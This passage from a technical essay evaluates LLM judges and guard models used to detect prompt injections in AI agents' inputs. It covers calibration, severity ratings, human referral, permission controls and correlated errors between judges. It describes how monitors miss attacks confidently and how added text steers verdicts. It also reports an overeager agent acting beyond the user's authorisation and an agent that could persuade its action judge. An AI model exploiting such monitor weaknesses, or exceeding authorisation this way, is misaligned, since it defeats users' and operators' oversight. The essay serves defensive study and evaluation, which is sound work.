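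GovTech's judge chooses among verbal levels instead, and software maps them to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These scores only rank the verdicts, so the numbers 1 to 6 would work equally well for setting a threshold. To turn a level into a probability, Le and colleagues would have to measure what share of messages at that level are attacks. That share depends on how common attacks are, so no fixed mapping from levels to probabilities can be right for all traffic.

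Two other methods take more work. A developer can ask the judge the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score, or train an activation probe on the judge's internal state. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that probes were better calibrated than either written confidence or repeated answers, and needed about a tenth of the computing power. The paper compared them on general judging tasks, not attack detection.

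### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

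Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, and gives 40 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 28 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.80, which is 0.15 below the confidence, and accuracy in the second is 0.70, which equals the confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, a judge that calls every output benign with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches no attacks. A good AUROC isn't evidence of calibration either, because a judge can rank every attack above every benign input and still have meaningless probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any correction that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

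### How well calibrated are guard models?

Much of the evidence comes from guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The models labelled users' prompts or chatbots' responses as safe or unsafe, so the results concern harmful content, not injections in tool outputs. On prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project.

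The models tended to be overconfident. On a set of prompts called WildGuardMix, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Most of the mistakes were unsafe prompts that the models failed to flag. The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts in the set and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones.

Some of the high ECE figures must also reflect underconfidence, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the model's error rate. On 239 harmful requests from HarmBench, Llama Guard 2 was wrong 11.3% of the time but had an ECE of 30.3%. At least 19 points of that must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

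The six models that could classify prompts were much worse calibrated on jailbreaks, with an average ECE of about 51% on HarmBench requests disguised as jailbreaks, compared with 37% on plain ones. Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 8.8% to 46.2% and WildGuard's from 6.3% to 34.9%, while two Aegis models were somewhat better calibrated on the jailbreaks. The plain and disguised requests come from different parts of HarmBench, so the disguise may not explain the whole difference.

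Liu, Huang and colleagues then tried three corrections that don't require retraining the model:

- Temperature scaling divides the raw scores z by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%, but no verdict changes.
- Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input, measures how far it leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and adjusts later answers for that lean.
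- Batch calibration estimates the lean from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

The table shows the average ECE, calculated from the published figures for each model.

| Correction | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary responses | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 50.8% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 49.1% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 43.9% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
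| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 54.2% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

None of the calibration methods came close to solving the problem. Contextual calibration helped most with jailbreak prompts, but it still left an average error of 44% and made calibration worse for responses. On ordinary prompts, it helped five of the six models slightly but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Temperature scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted on examples from the dataset being tested. The figures in the table use a temperature fitted on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. On WildGuardMix prompts, that temperature reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples reduced it to 19.9%.

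Newer work has improved confidence scores, but they still aren't dependable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be more consistent across texts with the same meaning. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but their ECE was still between 23% and 29% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best-calibrated guard model had an average ECE of 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models tested but had less reliable confidence, so a team can't assume that an accurate model's confidence is reliable.

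General-purpose models can be worse calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an ECE of 39% to 47% for GPT-4o, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence, and 65% to 74% for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often than that. These models were judging ordinary text, and an agent's operator today would have different models and a different task.

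### Why a correction may fail on new attacks

A correction fitted on known attacks assumes that a given score will keep corresponding to the same probability of an attack. Suppose a judge scores half of its test inputs 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and that 25% of the low-scoring inputs and 75% of the high-scoring ones are attacks, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose attackers learn to write injections that look like ordinary text, so that 75% of the low-scoring inputs and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are attacks. The distribution of scores is the same and half the inputs are still attacks, but the calibration error has risen from zero to 0.5.

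Afrin and Shihab use a case like this to show how little an operator can learn from the scores alone. They also prove that no correction based only on labelled old data and unlabelled new data can guarantee calibration on the new data. The operator has to get some of the new inputs labelled or assume that the old relation still holds.

Afrin and Shihab's experiments suggest that such failures are common even without an attacker. Eight small models judged answers to questions in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and reading. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, for 448 combinations of judge, first area and second area. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not).

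Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, made the judges' probabilities worse in 34% of cases, compared with 13% for temperature scaling, which fits one. Fitting the temperature on just 16 labelled answers from the new area reduced the 13% to 9%. With four somewhat stronger judges, Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 55% of cases, apparently because those judges' original probabilities were better. Each test had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

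Sixteen labelled examples may sound easy to collect, but for a new kind of attack the operator would first have to find some.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested three trained detectors and a Qwen2.5-7B judge on injections. He set each one's threshold to flag 1% of benign standalone prompts, then used the same threshold on documents with planted instructions from BIPIA. The judge missed 31% of the attacks in standalone prompts, but 81% of the planted instructions that changed the form of the assistant's answer, for example by translating it.

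The judge still ranked most of these attacks above the benign documents, with an AUROC of 0.91. Its scores for both had fallen, so the old threshold was too high and flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. An operator could correct part of this problem without any examples of attacks, by lowering the threshold until the judge flags 1% of the new benign documents.

The same step didn't help ProtectAI v2, one of the trained detectors. Its AUROC on these attacks was 0.42, worse than guessing, and it missed 99% of the attacks after its threshold was reset on the new benign documents. A new threshold can correct for a shift in scores, but it can't separate attacks from benign inputs that get the same scores.

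An ordinary calibration check may not reveal any of this. On BIPIA's scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.06. The set had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an ECE of about 0.07. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard's scores averaged 0.09, when the correct value was 1. This average isn't a fair test of calibration by itself, since even a perfectly calibrated detector gives lower scores to attacks that are hard to recognise, but it does show that an ECE computed mostly on benign inputs measures very little about how a detector scores attacks.

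### Severity ratings

A severity rating should estimate the harm an attack would do, assuming it works. Jev's recipe does this by rating how much harm would result if the assistant complied with the message. Li, Huang and colleagues tested Jev's repeatability by sending it 200 harmful and benign user requests again, twice each. The severity rating changed in 75% of the repeats, but the resulting action (such as passing or blocking the request) changed in only 1%.

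The two figures are compatible because Jev's rating is an average of its levels, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives level 1 a probability of 20% and level 2 a probability of 80%, the rating is 1.80. Moving one percentage point from level 1 to level 2 makes it 1.81, which counts as a change. The recipe only acts on severity when the rating crosses 2, so most small changes have no effect. They could still matter to an operator who sorts a review queue by the raw rating, or whose inputs often land close to a threshold.

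A repeatable rating can still be wrong, and researchers usually check accuracy against ratings by people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges and three people rated 80 samples of models' reasoning and responses from 1 to 5. The correlation between judges and people was about 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for responses. The correlation between one person and another was lower, at 0.74 and 0.78.

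A judge that rates everything one point lower than people do still correlates perfectly with them, so a high correlation can hide a constant difference. *StereoTales* (2026) found differences of this kind when 23 language models rated how harmful various stereotypes were. Gemini and Gemma models gave ratings up to about one point lower than people did, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human ones or slightly above them. An operator who changes the judge's model may therefore need to change the severity threshold too.

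Simple agreement rates can flatter a judge as well. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM's severity ratings of 100 counselling conversations with the verdicts of human annotators, counting any rating of 2 or more as harmful. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the conversations. But most were harmful, so two raters who mostly answered "harmful" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

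kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree 85% of the time and chance alone would give 76%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.38. The published values were between 0.33 and 0.39, which is only fair agreement.

In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated the risk of tool calls that agents had already carried out, from 0 to 3. Their ratings were within one point of each other 96.7% of the time. Two ratings picked at random on this four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time, and chance agreement would be higher if most calls deserved the same rating. The scale runs from "likely severe risk" to "certain no risk", so it mixes probability with harm.

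In *CAPSafe* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 used a 1-to-10 scale to rate the severity of hazards in tasks for robots and other embodied agents. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the models' combined ranking on 28 of 30 pairs of hazards. Each pair came from two different severity levels, so the test left out hazards of similar severity, which would be hardest to rank.

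There is little evidence on agents' inputs, and none of these studies compares human and LLM ratings of the harm a tool output would do if the agent obeyed it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) argues that security benchmarks lacked a reusable severity scale even for actions, and proposes one for recorded tool calls. Inputs are harder to rate than actions because the harm depends on what the agent can do. An instruction to delete files is harmless if the agent can only read them, so a judge needs to know the agent's permissions as well as the text.

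### Sending uncertain cases to people

The simplest way to add human review is to accept a judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. This can work even with poor calibration, as long as wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The operator can choose the threshold by checking a labelled sample instead of taking the percentages literally.

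Faulkner and colleagues measured how well such a system might work for three guard models. They trained separate models to estimate, from the text and the verdict, whether each verdict was right. The 13 datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and benign text, and each test used a dataset left out of training. The estimates were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 21% at best, but they were still useful for ranking verdicts. Without referral, the guard models were wrong 33% to 44% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts rated most likely to be right cut the error rate among them to 10%, but reviewers would have had to check the other 64% to 76%.

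Accepting an error rate of 15% would have left 48% to 62% of cases for people to check. Few operators could handle that many reviews, though these guard models made far more mistakes than a strong judge does on AgentDojo. The results are also slightly optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same data used to measure the error rates. People may not be allowed to read the text, either. Faulkner and colleagues designed their method for services with strict privacy rules, where uncertain cases would go to another automated check.

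An overall error rate is also a poor target when attacks are rare, because a judge that labels everything benign would easily meet it. Operators need to track the share of attacks that pass without review separately from false alarms.

Confident misses are the main weakness of this approach. In *Confidently Wrong*, the attacks that the trained detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, and those that the LLM judge missed scored near zero. Biswas calls this confidence on missed attacks "severity", but it doesn't measure harm. The detectors' scores were low partly because their thresholds were so low that any attack they missed had to score below 0.03. But most of the missed attacks scored well below the threshold, so a rule that refers uncertain cases for review would have let them through.

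Li, Huang and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Jev. They took 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged and added text meant to lower the severity rating. Seven then passed, all with a confidence below 0.7. The researchers assumed that every verdict below that threshold goes to a reviewer, who would therefore have seen all seven. The test doesn't cover the 21 harmful requests that Jev had missed without any added text.

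Referral thresholds also need checking after any change to the scores. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a correction fitted on other tasks lowered many scores while the threshold stayed at 0.5. The share of answers accepted without referral fell from 74% to 37%, and the total cost of errors and referrals rose by over 40%.

Harm should influence referral as much as uncertainty does. A reasonable rule is to refer an input when the probability of an attack times the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review. Under this rule, the agent can drop the smiley without a review but should refer the invoice. The invoice would need a review even if the judge had wrongly given it a probability of 0.001, because the expected loss would be $80 and a phone call costs less. For actions this costly, it is safer to require approval whatever the judge's confidence.

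Operators can also have people check a random sample of the inputs that the judge passed. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs, the judge passed about 9,894, of which four contained an injection. If that were a day's traffic, reviewing 100 of them at random each day would find a missed attack about once every 25 days. That is too slow to protect the agent, but it can reveal attacks that the judge rated harmless with high confidence, and it gives operators labelled examples for resetting the threshold.

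## Can the text being judged influence the verdict?

In most of the misses described so far, the judge simply mistook an attack for harmless text. A judge can also go wrong because something in the text changes how it judges. The judge is a language model, and the text may contain an attacker's injection, which is meant to influence language models.

A judge receives its instructions and the material to assess as one sequence of text, just as an agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The applicant writes the CV, which is part of the text the scoring model reads. Even training the model to prioritize its instructions doesn't enforce a boundary between them and the CV.

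Engineers fixed similar problems in older systems by separating instructions from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could imitate the signals by whistling. The phone company ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw until programmers began setting the form of a command before adding the user's input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because database commands have a strict grammar. Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models, because ordinary language lacks such a grammar.

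### Ordinary mistakes and steered verdicts

Suppose a judge marks an invoice as safe when it contains an injection. This is an ordinary mistake if the judge would have passed any version of that injection. But if it would have flagged the injection without some additional text, that text steered the verdict. You can't tell from a single verdict which happened, but the remedy depends on it. A better question or a stronger model may correct an ordinary mistake, whereas steering can succeed even when the judge is able to recognise the attack.

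Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that judges can collect the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. The judges had tools to check whether agents had completed their tasks, but the researchers added a false note about the outcome to the judges' instructions. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still failed it. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts.

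Another language model compared the judge's behaviour with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful changes to deference, meaning the judge reached the right conclusion and then gave way to the note. It attributed the rest to invented evidence or to stopping the investigation too early. The 40% is not an estimate of how often an injection would steer an input judge, because an attacker can't normally write in a judge's instructions and these judges weren't looking for attacks. But it does show that giving a judge access to the facts isn't enough to protect it.

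Text can influence a verdict without being hostile. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied judges that assess answers about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgements about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion. A filter that removes only obviously manipulative text would therefore solve only part of the problem.

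### Measuring the effect

To measure steering, a tester compares verdicts on the same item with and without the added text. Counting every wrong verdict afterwards would include mistakes the judge was already making. Brown and colleagues therefore count only verdicts that were right beforehand:

harmful flip rate = (right verdicts that became wrong) / (all verdicts that were right beforehand)

A judge may also change its answer when it receives exactly the same input again. Brown and colleagues reduce this effect by taking the majority of three verdicts with the note and three without it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, instead measure the unprompted changes and subtract them:

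excess = (share of verdicts that change with the added cue) − (share that change on a plain repeat)

Suppose a test combines the two methods, and a judge initially flags 80 of 100 attacks. When the tester adds text meant to steer the judge, the judge misses 20 of those 80, or 25%. When the tester repeats the 80 without the added text, the judge misses 4, or 5%. The added text therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points of the miss rate. The calculation leaves out the 20 attacks missed at the start, so a judge that catches very few attacks can still have a low flip rate. The flip rate is informative only alongside the original detection rate.

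Subtracting the verdict changes that happen by chance can reverse a comparison between judges. Lukassen and colleagues had eight typed judges and seven LLM judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. By the raw share of changed verdicts, the median typed judge seemed harder to sway than the median LLM judge from 2026 in eight of the eleven tests compared. Typed judges almost never change a verdict by chance, so the subtraction barely lowers their share. After it, the median typed judge was harder to sway in only three tests.

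Some studies measure how stable verdicts are without checking which verdict was right. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict on altered text with its verdict on the original, because judges lean in different directions even on clean text. This comparison isolates the effect of the alteration, but it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. The harmful flip rate is more useful to an operator who wants to know how many attacks will get through.

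### Differences between judges and tasks

Research on the security of LLM judges is still thin. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail, including some that used judges as a defence or only to evaluate other systems. They conclude that judges have significant vulnerabilities. A judge's vulnerability depends on what it is judging.

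Li, Huang and colleagues compared how often added text changed the decisions of Jev, five LLM judges and two smaller classifiers. Jev was the most robust at screening harmful requests from users. One alteration reversed 9% of its blocks, compared with 56% of GPT-6 Astra's. But a set of alterations that reversed none of Jev's decisions on those requests reversed 19% to 29% of its correct flags on phishing emails. Jev had caught only 62% of the phishing emails before the alterations, so its detection rate would fall to between 44% and 50% if it still missed the rest.

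Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev resists steering when it has a clear rule to check but is easier to steer when the task calls for an overall judgement. Neither result is about judging tool outputs, so an operator can't use them to rank the judges for that task.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that the kind of alteration explained 25% of the variation in how far the probabilities moved, while the choice of typed judge explained 1.4%. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found more consistent differences between judges that label content as safe or unsafe. In all four of its experiments, Nemotron-safety-guard was the judge most likely to change its verdict when the context changed.

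The same paper found that judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with less common words. If this also holds for injections, judges would be easiest to steer on the unfamiliar attacks that defenders most want them to catch. The experiments varied the context around prompts and did not test whether the effect occurs with attacks against agents.

A single robustness score would hide all these differences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's score along with which cases it judged and how sensitive it was to changes in them. For an agent, that means measuring steering on the kinds of tool output the agent receives.

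### Restricting the answer

A typed judge, which can return only fixed answers, can't leak data or call a tool, whatever it reads. This limits the damage to a wrong verdict, but the text can still change which answer the judge gives. Lukassen and colleagues found that every typed judge they tested showed bias in three to eight of twelve tests. They counted a bias only if the judge reacted wrongly to clearly more than 5% of prompts beyond chance. One kind of rewriting lowered a typical typed judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although it may also have made the better answer less clear.

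Removing free text can even make a judge easier to steer. In one test, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while two typed judges built on it changed 26% and 27%. The typed judges also had extra training and gave no explanation, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the fixed format.

Verdicts given with less confidence were generally easier to reverse. In most of the tests, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed judges gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. But two kinds of alteration reversed even confident verdicts, so referring uncertain cases to a person would not catch those reversals. Good calibration didn't prevent reversals either.

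Telling a judge to ignore something does not reliably work. The judges in these tests were instructed to disregard the order of the two answers, yet all eight typed judges changed verdicts when the answers were swapped. A developer can offset the effect of order by asking in both orders and averaging the results, but injected text has no opposite version to average against. The simple remedies that Brown and colleagues tried also reduced harmful changes but did not eliminate them, and sometimes discarded corrections when the note was right.

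### Limiting what the judge reads

Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the judge. Claude Code's action judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tool outputs so that the agent can't persuade the judge to allow an action. When Anthropic put both back, the judge did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Showing the judge only the tool calls reduced misses further, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

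Keeping hostile text away from that judge doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission for the action.

Google's Chrome browser has a similar check on its agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate Gemini model that sees only metadata about each proposed action, never the web page, and can only approve or reject the action. Parker acknowledges that this model has less context but argues that its task is also simpler. Text on a web page can't reach the model directly, but a hijacked agent still chooses which actions to propose. Parker gives no error rates for the check.

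Both of these models judge actions. An input judge can't have the same protection, because it has to assess the untrusted text itself. Shortening that text helps only partly. AgentWatcher, for example, gives its judge the three passages that most influenced the agent, and in a successful attack those are likely to include the attacker's words.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that agents will still need language models for some security decisions, because fixed rules can't anticipate every legitimate change of plan. They propose giving the model a structured description of the change and a narrow question, without the raw web page or email. Alternatively, a model could write a check for ordinary software to run. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, for example, the software would accept only a number from the correct table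 cell and ignore the prose around it.

*APEX* (2026) points out that some defences use the record of an agent's run to reconstruct what the agent should be doing, and that this record already contains the attacker's text. The attacker can then influence both the agent's actions and the standard for judging them.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

External permission controls use ordinary software to check each of the agent's actions against a policy and block any the policy doesn't allow, whatever the agent has read. They don't try to recognise attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for limiting the damage in this way because input classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Detecting one can be as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside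 party, a separate safeguard either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

David C passes on a rule for such policies: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools a stranger shouldn't use.

Strict policies can block legitimate work and still leave gaps. CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this kind, has a payment policy for AgentDojo that requires the recipient to come from the user. Xiang and colleagues note that this would stop an agent from paying a bill whose account details are in an email, even if the user had asked it to. The policy also doesn't limit the amount, so an agent that looks up a price on a hostile web page could pay the right person too much.

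Asking the user to approve such cases helps only if the user pays attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and warns that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Narisetty and colleagues write that controls on actions don't prevent harm in the agent's text. For example, a policy on payments can't stop an injection from distorting a contract summary.

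Published results for these controls look strong. In its developers' tests, a system called Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks under attack with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop, compared with 84% of tasks for an undefended agent. But in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that these defences, too, had been validated on static tests. The same method had made earlier defences look strong until adaptive attacks got past them. (The warning is slightly too broad, since they acknowledge that Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks of their own.)

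The tasks in these tests can also make a defence look better than it is. Xiang and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) argues that a defence can therefore look secure by holding the agent to its first plan, even though it would block legitimate steps in less predictable work.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small adaptive test of Progent with a Qwen2.5-7B agent. They repeated it three times on eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo.

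| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but Narisetty and colleagues think it may have been less persuasive to the agent itself. In one of the three parts, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two allow a comparison. Progent also made the agent complete far fewer tasks and required about 15 times as many model calls. The results are consistent with external controls being harder to defeat than judges, but Narisetty and colleagues tested only one attack design on a weak agent. They did not test an attack that uses only actions the agent is permitted to take, which an external control would have no rule to block.

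## Does adding a second judge reduce error?

A second judge can catch an attack that the first one missed, but only if the two make different mistakes. That depends partly on whether the first judge's error was random or systematic. A judge makes random errors when its verdict on the same input varies between runs, and systematic errors when it misses the same kind of attack every time. Asking the same judge again can correct only the random errors.

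### Asking the same judge again

Li, Huang and colleagues reran each judge twice on the same inputs and counted how often the resulting action changed. They used 200 harmful and benign user requests and 200 phishing and legitimate emails.

| Judge | Actions changed, user requests | Actions changed, emails |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
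| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The rates could differ for tool outputs, since neither task was injection detection. Some of the changes on the user requests may also have been between sending a message to review and blocking it, which matters less than a change between blocking and passing.

Jev chose the same action every time it judged the same email, and it missed 38% of the phishing emails. Those misses all appear systematic in this test, and asking Jev again would not have caught any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes changed its action, and it missed 39%. Phishing emails made up half the test. Even if all of Sol's changes were on those emails, taking the majority of many repeated verdicts could have lowered its miss rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

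Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote tends to reduce error only slightly. Suppose a judge always flags 70 out of 100 attacks, never flags 20, and flags each of the other 10 on 80% of runs. A single run misses 22 attacks on average, and a majority vote over three runs misses about 21, because repeated runs can't catch the 20 that the judge never flags.

Majority voting also lowers the detection rate for attacks that the judge only occasionally notices. If it flags an attack on 10% of runs, a majority of three runs will flag it less than 3% of the time. Acting when any of the three runs flags the attack raises the figure to 27%, but also causes more false alarms. Attackers can exploit the judge's randomness if the system lets them resend the same text. An attack that the judge flags on 80% of runs has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

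### What two judges miss together

A second judge can correct the first judge's systematic errors only if it makes different ones. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks. But if the second judge misses 70% of the attacks that the first one misses, both miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of attacks.

The operator also has to decide what to do when the judges disagree. The table assumes that false alarms are independent.

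| Rule | Missed attacks, independent errors | Missed attacks, 70% shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge only | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Flag if either judge objects | 4% | 14% | 9.75% |
| Flag only if both object | 36% | 26% | 0.25% |

If the two judges tend to miss the same attacks, the "either" rule raises detection by 6 percentage points but nearly doubles the false alarms. If one input in a thousand is an attack, precision falls from 1.6% with one judge to 0.9% with two. False alarms increase less if the judges also tend to flag the same harmless inputs, because an email flagged by both interrupts the agent only once.

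An operator can also catch more attacks by lowering a single judge's threshold, as happened with the Llama judge in Liu's AgentDojo test. A second judge is worth adding only if it catches more attacks than a lower threshold would at the same false-positive rate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

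share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two judges that each miss 20% of attacks, the total is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the 14% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. Finding more accurate judges can reduce joint misses more than finding more varied ones. At a correlation of 0.36, these two judges would both miss 9.8% of attacks. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each judge's miss rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%.

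### How much error do language models share?

Most measurements of shared error come from exam questions and other general tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

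These percentages don't apply directly to a judge that answers yes or no. When two such judges are both wrong, they always give the same answer, because only one wrong answer is possible. The useful measure for a defender is how often both are wrong about the same input.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They measured this with the models' answers and with activation probes, and used two kinds of probe to compare pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one kind, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.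 Choosing a second judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch what the first one misses.

Agreement between two models can also be poor evidence that they are right. In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. A classifier they trained to detect these shared errors reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones.

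A tester can find some shared errors without labels by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But this method can't find consistent systematic errors, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Larger panels

Adding more judges gives diminishing returns if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

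effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were worth almost 2.0, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two related tests, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli could only identify the best one after seeing the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may involve sentences with disputable meanings, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

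*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result with legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

A defender can act whenever any judge flags a possible attack, an option that isn't available on a multiple-choice exam. Only attacks that every judge misses then get through, but the defender also has to deal with every judge's false alarms.

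The correlations between pairs of judges aren't enough to estimate how many attacks every judge will miss. Suppose three judges each miss 20 out of 100 attacks and each pair has 4 misses in common, as expected if their errors were independent. The number of attacks that all three miss could be 4, if every pair shares the same misses, or 0, if each pair shares different ones.

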